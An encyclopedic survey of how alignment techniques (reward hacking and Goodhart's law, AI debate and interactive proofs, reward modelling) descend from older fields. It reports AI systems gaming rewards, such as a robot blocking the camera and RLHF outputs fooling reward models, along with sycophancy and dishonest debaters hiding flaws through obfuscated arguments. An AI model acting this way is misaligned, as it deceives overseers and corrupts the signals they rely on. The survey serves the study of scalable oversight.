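# Rediscovery and repurposing of older ideas in AI alignment techniques

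## What rediscovery and repurposing mean, and why they matter for alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of its techniques are related to older ideas in computer science, statistics, economics, political theory or neuroscience. Sometimes alignment researchers took an idea from another discipline and credited it. At other times they arrived at an idea that another discipline had published decades earlier, apparently without knowing about the earlier work. How often each has happened bears on whether researchers should search the older literatures for more ideas.

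### Language models and alignment

Much present alignment research concerns language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described what is essentially a language model many decades ago, as Burden et al. (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Developers build a modern language model in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result can continue almost any text, but it often behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of data.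 They usually begin by training it to imitate sample answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely.

Burden et al. define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. They divide the problem into two parts. Outer alignment means finding a training set-up that rewards the behaviour people actually want. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues the task, rather than appearing to while serving some other goal.

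Three families of technique come up throughout the field. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people or weaker systems judge work they could not check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the need for it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. The best-known proposal for scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and training rewards the winner. Its theory comes from interactive proofs in computer science.

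Learning from human preferences addresses the same shortage of good reward signals by modelling human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Interpretability, the remaining family, aims to explain what a network does from its internal computations. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its forerunners include sparse coding in neuroscience.

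Each family depends on assumptions that could fail. Dung and Mai list several: that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, that human raters recognise good work when they see it, that reward models accurately represent what raters prefer, and that safety-relevant behaviour corresponds to stable internal representations. Older work might help mainly because courts, survey researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists have had reason to study assumptions like these for much longer than AI researchers have.

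### How an old idea and a new one can be related

Two papers that contain the same idea may stand in any of four relations.

- **Repurposing** is knowingly taking an existing idea and putting it to a new use.
- **Rediscovery** is finding again, without knowing it, a result or method that somebody had already published.
- **Independent invention** is arriving at the same idea when neither party could have read the other, typically because they worked at about the same time.
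- **A resemblance noticed afterwards** is a likeness that a later reader points out. It leaves open how the likeness came about, and sometimes whether it goes very deep.

The distinction between rediscovery and independent invention matters because a literature search could in principle have prevented the first but not the second, where the other paper did not exist yet.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell which relation holds. A citation in the first paper on a technique is the best single sign of repurposing, provided that the paper builds on the cited work and does not just list it among related research. A missing citation is weaker evidence of rediscovery, since people leave out what they take to be common knowledge. Acknowledgements and interviews can show where the authors got the idea, though people tend to remember events in a neater order than they happened. Shared definitions,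 equations or proof steps count most when the new paper repeats arbitrary choices from the old one. Where the problem leaves little choice of mathematics, two groups can easily derive it separately. A co-author who trained in the older discipline could easily have brought the idea along, but that background does not prove that they did. Rediscovery is the hardest relation to establish, because it requires evidence that somebody did not know about the earlier work.

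### An example: measures that fail once they become targets

In the mid-1970s, three people in different fields described the same problem with measurement. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these measures no longer tracked income reliably, and the breakdown seemed worst for the ones the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a "law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

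Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, stated a broader version. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his cases, a programme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to particular test items. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected similar cases from organisations in a 1975 article, which he later updated as Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained only when the company paid too little, so new employees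 soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where it is called reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) defines this as gaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in how designers specified the reward. A simulated robot that was meant to learn to grasp an object instead fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. Language models trained with RLHF have produced text that the reward model scores very highly but human raters judge to be bad. Such cases are not rare. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which Pan and colleagues hand-wrote imperfect rewards for a range of environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

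Writers in the 1970s arrived at the problem partly independently. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that Campbell and Goodhart each noticed it on their own, Campbell first. But Campbell and Kerr also drew on earlier work. Campbell cited V. F. Ridgway's 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, and Kerr used the term "goal displacement", which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, connect with the sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 work. John and colleagues find the same pattern in more than twenty settings, from monetary policy to animal courtship signals, and say that people have "discovered and rediscovered" it in these settings.

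Their list includes school tests, wartime body counts, search-engine rankings and the selection of embryos. They argue that all these cases share a structure in which a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to an imperfect proxy, and that the proxy can drift away from the goal even if the agents don't intend to deceive.

The evidence is mixed on whether machine learning took this idea from economics or rediscovered it. By the citation test, the field knew of Goodhart's law by 2016 at the latest, when Amodei and colleagues cited Goodhart's paper and listed the law among six ways that reward hacking can arise. In their example, a designer notices that a robot's cleaning success correlates with how much bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. But they also point to earlier work within computing. In 2002, researchers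 described a circuit, evolved by a genetic algorithm to keep time, that had turned into a radio and picked up signals from a nearby computer. Theorists had been writing about agents that tamper with their own reward since at least 2011. The field therefore seems to have learned of the phenomenon through its own experiments and theory, and taken the name from economics.

There was no formalism to share, because Goodhart's remark had none. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supplied some, and separated four mechanisms:

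- In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score also chooses lucky noise.
- In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the system into unusual states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher changes the grades directly.
- In the adversarial case, other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy.

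A short calculation shows why the regressional mechanism is unavoidable. If the proxy is M = G + e, where the goal G and the noise e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected value of G given a measured score m is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). When the goal and the noise have equal variance, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 5, and the shortfall grows with the score.

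Later work borrowed openly from economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat a misspecified reward as an incomplete contract, an agreement that cannot spell out what the parties want in every circumstance. This is repurposing by almost any test, since they say what they are borrowing and review the literature it comes from, and Gillian Hadfield is herself a scholar of law and economics. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use the economists' principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf, to model an incomplete reward. In their model, resources are limited and the reward includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low, and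 show that letting the person revise the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. Goodhart himself later co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which analyses prediction when the people whose data a model uses can manipulate those data at a cost.

A resemblance alone proves little about whether one idea influenced another. Kerr's 1995 table of follies includes managers who hope for candour but reward "agreeing with the boss". This resembles a familiar problem in RLHF called sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The parallel is good, but it isn't evidence that anyone who studied sycophancy had read Kerr.

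### What is at stake

The obvious risk of not knowing the older literature is duplicating its work. Goodhart's law began as a joke at a conference, so machine-learning researchers probably had little to duplicate. The risk is greater with the economics of incentives, where Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to technical results on incomplete contracts that they think alignment researchers could use.

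Researchers can also miss earlier warnings. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, for instance by averaging them or taking the minimum, because a combination may be harder to hack. About forty years earlier, Campbell had expressed the same hope for social indicators, but noted that Ridgway doubted it. The 2016 paper doesn't cite Campbell, Ridgway or Kerr. Amodei and colleagues did recognise that some bad behaviour might fool all the rewards at once, so the omission did little harm here, but reading Ridgway would have given them reason to doubt the idea from the start.

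Tools that alignment researchers have missed are harder to count. Campbell wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed to resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, and to examine how outsiders had exposed the ones that failed. Amodei and colleagues list ten remedies, which they describe as machine-learning approaches, and none is quite like Campbell's proposal. Whether his proposal would help in designing rewards is an open question.

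Credit is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects which earlier work people find. Amodei and colleagues credit Goodhart with saying that a metric used as a target "ceases to be a good metric". That wording is close to a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and quite far from Goodhart's own. A reader who follows the citation finds a paper on British monetary policy, but not Campbell's and Kerr's cases, which are much closer to the problem of designing rewards.

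But reading old papers takes time away from experiments, and most papers that resemble an alignment problem may not help solve it. The known successes are also a biased sample, because people tend to report borrowing an idea only when it worked. Researchers therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether neglected literatures (published work that bears on an alignment problem but that alignment researchers rarely cite) predictably contain useful tools. The second is whether researchers can search these literatures systematically or must wait for someone who happens to have read both them and the alignment literature.

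## Debate and its descent from interactive proofs

Debate is the clearest case of repurposing in alignment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents the method as an analogy to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Later researchers have repaired the method several times with further ideas from the same field. Still, the inventors seem to have drawn on less of the older work than one might expect.

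### What theorists knew about untrusted provers

A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose answers are easy to check, though perhaps hard to find. For example, a computer may take a very long time to fill in a very large sudoku grid, but it can check a finished grid quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For example, a program with modest memory can count the primes below an astronomically large number by testing each number in turn and keeping a tally. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger than either.

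An interactive proof lets a limited checker learn from a powerful adviser who might be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed the idea in 1985. A verifier limited to polynomial time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with small probability. If the verifier didn't toss coins, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, so the interaction would add nothing to an ordinary NP proof. With coin tosses, the verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir showed in a result known as IP = PSPACE.

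Shamir's proof uses arithmetization, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial over a finite set of numbers. A lying prover has to defend a polynomial that differs from the true one, and two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier checks one of a million points at random, it misses the lie with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. However, the verifier needs the formula written out to run this check.

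Debate is more closely related to work on competing provers. In 1981, before interactive proofs had a name, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer described alternating machines, which evaluate statements of the form "there is a move for me such that, for every reply of yours, there is a move for me", and so on. In polynomial time, these machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Uriel Feige, Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz later introduced refereed games, in which a verifier exchanges private messages with two unbounded provers who argue opposite sides. Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that a single round of questions in these games covers PSPACE and that polynomially many rounds cover EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, as Kol and Raz (2014) describe in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*.

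Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) even used the word "debate", in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They imagined two election candidates and a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of what they say. Formally, player 1 argues that an input has some property, player 0 argues that it does not, and a verifier picks the winner. They proved that the problems in PSPACE are exactly those that a verifier can decide by tossing a number of coins logarithmic in the input's length and reading a constant number of bits of the debate.

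### Two debaters and a human judge

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems act as the provers and a human judge acts as the verifier. Both systems see a question and each state an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

In their mathematical analysis, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time program H. If H answers questions directly, it can handle problems in P, which they compare with training on human demonstrations. If an AI system proposes an answer and H only checks it, the pair can handle NP, which they compare with ordinary reinforcement learning. If an opponent can then reply, the test becomes whether there is a statement x that H approves for every reply y. Each further statement adds another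 "there is" or "for every", and when the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle all of PSPACE.

The proof is short and relies on a textbook theorem that one can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a statement that alternates "there is" and "for every" and ends in a condition H can check. One debater, Alice, chooses the values after "there is", and the other, Bob, chooses those after "for every". If the statement is true, Alice can always keep it true whatever Bob chooses, and if it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. The debater on the correct side therefore wins under optimal play.

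A debate can be short because it follows one path through a tree of arguments that nobody could read in full. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches and the temperatures, because a debater who abandons a line of argument for a new one loses. The method depends on the paper's central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

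Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an alignment proposal in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for an AI system. Complexity theory gave them a reason to expect the two methods to be about equally powerful, since PSPACE can be defined in terms of either adversarial games or recursion. "AI Safety via Debate" cites a single textbook for the theory, and none of the papers on interactive proofs, refereed games or debate systems. The researchers therefore knowingly put the general theory to a new use, but they probably worked out the details of debate independently.

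### Halving a dispute

One of those details, the narrowing of a dispute to a single step, has its own history. Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps. Alice and Bob agree on its starting state but disagree about its final state, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice states what the program's memory contained after step 512. The error must lie in the second half if Bob accepts this, and in the first half if he rejects it. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after ten rounds only one remains. The debaters agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the judge carries out the step and declares a winner. A million steps would take 20 rounds.

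Irving and colleagues describe this procedure without a citation, along with a version for counting primes in which Bob points to the half of the range that Alice has miscounted. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had published the idea seven years earlier in research on cloud computing, where they called it refereed delegation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) considers a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers and wants the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. When two servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the running time. In each round, the servers can send a short fingerprint of their memory instead of the whole memory. A longer version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype called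 Quin that did this for Windows programs on live cloud servers.

The close resemblance is more likely to come from a common ancestor than from rediscovery. Walter Savitch used the same midpoint trick in a 1970 theorem about memory, and the debate paper cites a theorem whose textbook proof also uses it. Any computer scientist who learned that proof already knew the halving protocol. Theoretical computer science has a clearer case of independent invention. Kol and Raz report that Canetti's group separately arrived at the idea of delegating work to competing clouds, and at a result similar to one of theirs.

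Practical experience was most of what the delegation papers could have offered alignment researchers in 2018. The papers described a working system and stated explicitly that it required one of the servers to be honest. Debate can't assume that one of the debaters is honest, so training has to produce that honesty.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of an image, and they trained it beforehand on randomly chosen bright pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, and the judge then decided which claim fitted better. The players chose each pixel by search rather than learning, trying 10,000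 continuations per move with full access to the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar free to change story | Honest player's wins, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Honest players did much better than random pixels, but a good part of the gain came from making the liar name a digit at the start. With four pixels, this commitment added about 25 percentage points and the rest of the game added about 12. Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not refute a false 8 by pointing to a dark spot where the stroke should have been.

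The experiment shows that an honest player can steer a weak judge when the players cannot fake the facts they show. It is weak evidence about debates in language, where debaters can also invent facts. The team also played an informal version with people, in which two debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who is allowed to see one pixel from each debater. The team found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal trials to others.

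### What did not carry over

Irving and colleagues said that the complexity results were only analogies. The theory assumes, for example, that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models do not, so an honest one may be unable to find the winning reply even though it exists.

The theory also assumes a judge who never errs. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. One suggested remedy was a majority vote among several judges. That works well if judges make unrelated mistakes, but *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that human biases are highly correlated across judges. The institute lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem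 for debate.

The algebraic technique of arithmetization works on a written formula, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. So theorists model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) cite two results from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE becomes false once the computation may consult an oracle. The PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three bits of it, also fails in this setting.

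The basic debate result still holds, because alternation and halving don't depend on what happens inside a step. Theorists say such a result relativizes, and this is the main technical reason for having a second debater. But Feige and Kilian reached EXP with arithmetization, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes, and Condon and colleagues built their constant-bit verifier on the PCP theorem. Neither proof carries over as it stands. Alignment researchers could adopt the 1981 framework almost intact, but the more celebrated results of the 1990s were much less useful to them.

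Halving can fail when the steps involve chance. Alice can pick the "random" outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no single wrong step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Making honesty affordable

In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed both the unlimited debaters and the noise. They openly based their model on doubly-efficient interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum (also a co-inventor of refereed delegation) had designed for delegating computations. In such a proof, the honest prover should do little more work than the task requires, and the verifier should do far less.

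The new protocols give debate the same guarantee, that an honest debater can win in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, the debaters' work grows roughly as T log T and the verifier's as S log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. If a language model drafted a contract, for example, a human would check a fixed number of sentences regardless of its length. The protocols also work when human answers are partly random, and the team formalised the main theorem for that case in the proof checker Lean.

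The drawback is that the debaters must be able to write out the complete reasoning behind an answer, in steps that a careful human could check one by one. A programmer, for instance, would have to document every piece of the code in advance, in enough detail to answer any objection a reviewer might raise, whereas the original debate let the reviewer go straight to the doubtful function.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the judge must read by using cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced to debate in 2020. Suppose that a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations called gates, computes the answer. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its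 two inputs, which total at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

The paper also proves that querying a logarithmic number of bits is enough to decide everything that efficient debate can decide, and that no protocol can use far fewer if the answer depends on every bit of the input. For a million-bit input, it estimates about 20 queries, which is near the minimum. If the number of gates in the circuit were the square of the input's length, the paper's formula would still give only about 43. Both figures assume unbounded debaters, and the paper lists whether the bound holds without that assumption as an open question.

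In the earlier result, by Condon and colleagues, the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. The later result also counts the bits of the input that the verifier reads, so the two do not conflict. The later paper has seven references, none of them to the work on checkable debates. The omission is probably not due to ignorance, since Mario Szegedy, who co-wrote the paper, helped to prove the PCP theorem on which the earlier result depends.

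The older line of work has continued on its own. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026), which cites no AI safety research, studies debates before a verifier with a small fixed memory. The verifier secretly spot-checks one part of what the prover reports. In earlier versions, a lie about some other part could trap the verifier in a round that never ended. Gezer lets the opposing player concede a round as soon as the prover lies, which starts a new round with a new spot check. The verifier eventually catches a prover who has to lie in every round. Gezer suggests that concessions may help in other debates where an honest player can recognise a lie, and a designer of AI debates could reasonably try them.

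### Arguments with hidden flaws

In 2020, Barnes described a more serious difficulty that had come up in experiments on debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of them false, then splits each subclaim into 100 more, and each of those into another 100. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but if he can only guess where the flaw lies, his chance of finding it in three rounds is one in a million. Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

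In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (first version 2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find the flaw, Bob can give many subclaims low probabilities, and Alice loses because she cannot reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

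The protocol also rejects some good arguments. Since Bob can defeat a claim by spreading doubt, an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. The authors accept this as an error on the side of safety. The first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found the mistake and corrected it by using the plain probability of each subclaim instead.

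AISI lists several remaining shortcomings. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and the theorems assume that any unstable steps are known to everyone. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen.

In October 2026 the three newcomers and Brown-Cohen removed the last two limitations with *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob can either dispute one or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has lied about at least 17, and checking one of her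 66 at random exposes a lie more than a quarter of the time. But if she says that only 50 support it, one false report could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50, so he wins by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

To measure sensitivity in general, Li and colleagues borrowed fractional block sensitivity (ρ) from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. In the example of the papers, ρ is about 4. If every claim splits in this way through three levels, one run of the debate reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 300 runs would then catch a lie with 99% probability, whereas reading the full tree would require checking 99³, or 970,299, claims. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does.

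They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box. Further progress would therefore require some assumption about how people judge. Psychology and survey research seem more likely sources for that assumption than complexity theory.

### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. They ask when a single untrusted prover would be enough. Kalai helped invent the doubly-efficient proofs that debate researchers had borrowed three years earlier.

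A complete solution is impossible, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the outcome depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. In one of their protocols, which is secure against provers limited to polynomial time, the number of checks grows only as 1/ε, so halving the tolerated error doubles the number of checks. In the second exception, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and a single query is enough. One can convert a database into that form, but there is no reason to think that human judgment has it.

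Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition is a special case of their own sensitivity bound. So whether they use one prover or two, researchers have arrived at much the same requirement that a conclusion must survive mistakes in a few of its supports. This is sensible for an argument that rests on human opinion, but AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a model may first have to interpret a vague question, and if it gets that wrong, no amount of careful evidence afterwards will help.

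Other theorists have begun to borrow as openly. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends refereed delegation from computations to machine-learning models, with two competing provers helping a learner assess a model's quality. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of scalable oversight should centre on learning, which the PSPACE result leaves out. We can infer little about AI systems from optimal play in a game unless training can find it.

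### Experiments with language models

The best-known experiments use a reading test in which the debaters can see a long story and the judge cannot. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate between stronger models, compared with 48% without help. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate and 60% without help. Julian Michael and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying.

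In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models in every role. Debate did better than a single adviser throughout. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and logic. Li and colleagues see some evidence in such work that debate helps certain limited judges.

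Irving and colleagues wanted to oversee systems that think better than the judge, and proposed testing debate with debaters who only know more than the judge. The results of these experiments are mixed, and are strongest where debaters can quote the decisive passage. A debater who thinks better than the judge may have no such simple evidence to show, so the results may overstate how well debate would work on problems that are hard to reason about.

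Prover-verifier games, a related method, train a single prover against a weaker verifier that also learns. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied this to school mathematics in 2024. They trained a large model alternately to write correct solutions and wrong solutions that a small model would accept in both cases. The correct solutions became easier for people to check. Debate has also influenced practical training. Li and colleagues cite a large-scale programme from 2025 in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

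### The literature on argument

Like complexity theory, formal argumentation is an older field relevant to two parties arguing before a judge. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied it for decades, and its absence from work on debate is a natural example for complaints such as the "Alignment Gaps" post. Irving and colleagues cite psychologists on biased reasoning and a radio programme on competitive debating, and they recommend studying when legal arguments reach the truth, but they cite nothing on the formal theory of argument.

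The central paper in that theory, published by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. In the holiday example, the reply about expedited passports stands because nobody answers it. It defeats the objection about the passport, so the argument for Bali stands and the one for Alaska doesn't. Later researchers turned this into dialogue games, in which an argument stands exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy against an opponent. These games clearly resemble debate, and for a simple chain of replies the theory adds nothing to the 2018 proposal.

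Formal argumentation theory would have added more where arguments do not form a chain. If two claims attack each other and nothing else bears on the matter, Dung's most cautious rule leaves both undecided. Debate also needs a way to leave claims undecided. The 2018 paper discusses how a debater might admit ignorance and defend that admission, but it does not settle what the judge should do when neither side has shown its case. Work on burdens of proof, much of it by researchers who model legal reasoning, deals with that situation directly. Other work studies how several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, which Irving and colleagues thought debates might handle badly.

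Commitment is probably the most useful idea they missed. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in a dialogue a commitment store, a public list of the statements the speaker has made and not withdrawn. Later authors worked out rules for when a speaker may retract a statement and what else the speaker must then retract. In the digit experiment, forcing the liar to commit to one claim had at least as much effect as the rest of the game. A designer who knew Hamblin's work would have had a reason to expect this, and existing rules to try in debates held in words.

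Some argumentation researchers had also studied incentives. In 2008 Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson asked when self-interested agents would reveal all their arguments rather than hide inconvenient ones, and found conditions under which honesty is in their interest. But their agents start with a fixed stock of arguments, and a mechanical rule determines which ones stand. They do not face a judge who may fail to understand an argument, or an opponent who can hide a flaw where nobody will find it. The tools that eventually helped with hidden flaws came from complexity theory, so reading the argumentation literature in 2018 probably would not have spared anyone the work of dealing with them, though it might have led to better rules for the judge.

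## Reward modelling and its descent from the measurement of preference

Psychologists, statisticians and economists have been turning choices into numbers since the 1920s. Researchers developing reward models for RLHF adopted one of the older formulas almost unchanged and cited it, so reward modelling is mostly a case of repurposing. But the formula had already been rediscovered once, and it rests on assumptions that other disciplines had tested and often found wrong.

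### A formula with several discoverers

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. In 1927 he proposed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. When people compare two items, they choose the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two have similar average strengths, people choose each about half the time, so how often they choose one over the other shows how far apart the averages are.

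The mathematician Ernst Zermelo met a similar problem in chess. If players in a tournament don't all face the same opponents, counting wins is unfair to those who had harder games. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength, and assumed that a player's chance of beating an opponent is that player's share of their combined strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) dates his work to 1928. He and Thurstone wrote at almost the same time, in different disciplines and with different formulas, so they seem to have developed their ideas independently.

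Few people developed either idea over the next quarter of a century. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published Zermelo's model, believing it was new. Hamilton and colleagues say that the pair "independently rediscovered it". The statistician Henery derived the model by maximising entropy in 1986, and another statistician, Joe, did the same in 1988, apparently without having seen Henery's paper.

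People keep finding this model partly because several reasonable requirements lead to it. In 1955 I. J. Good required that odds multiply, which is enough to derive the formula. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 3 to 1 that B beats C, they should be 9 to 1 that A beats C. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce started instead from his choice axiom. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) describes the axiom as requiring the ratio between the chances of choosing two options to be independent of what else is on offer. A diner who picks soup twice as often as salad from a short menu should also do so from a long one. Luce knew the earlier work, and his book discusses Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's.

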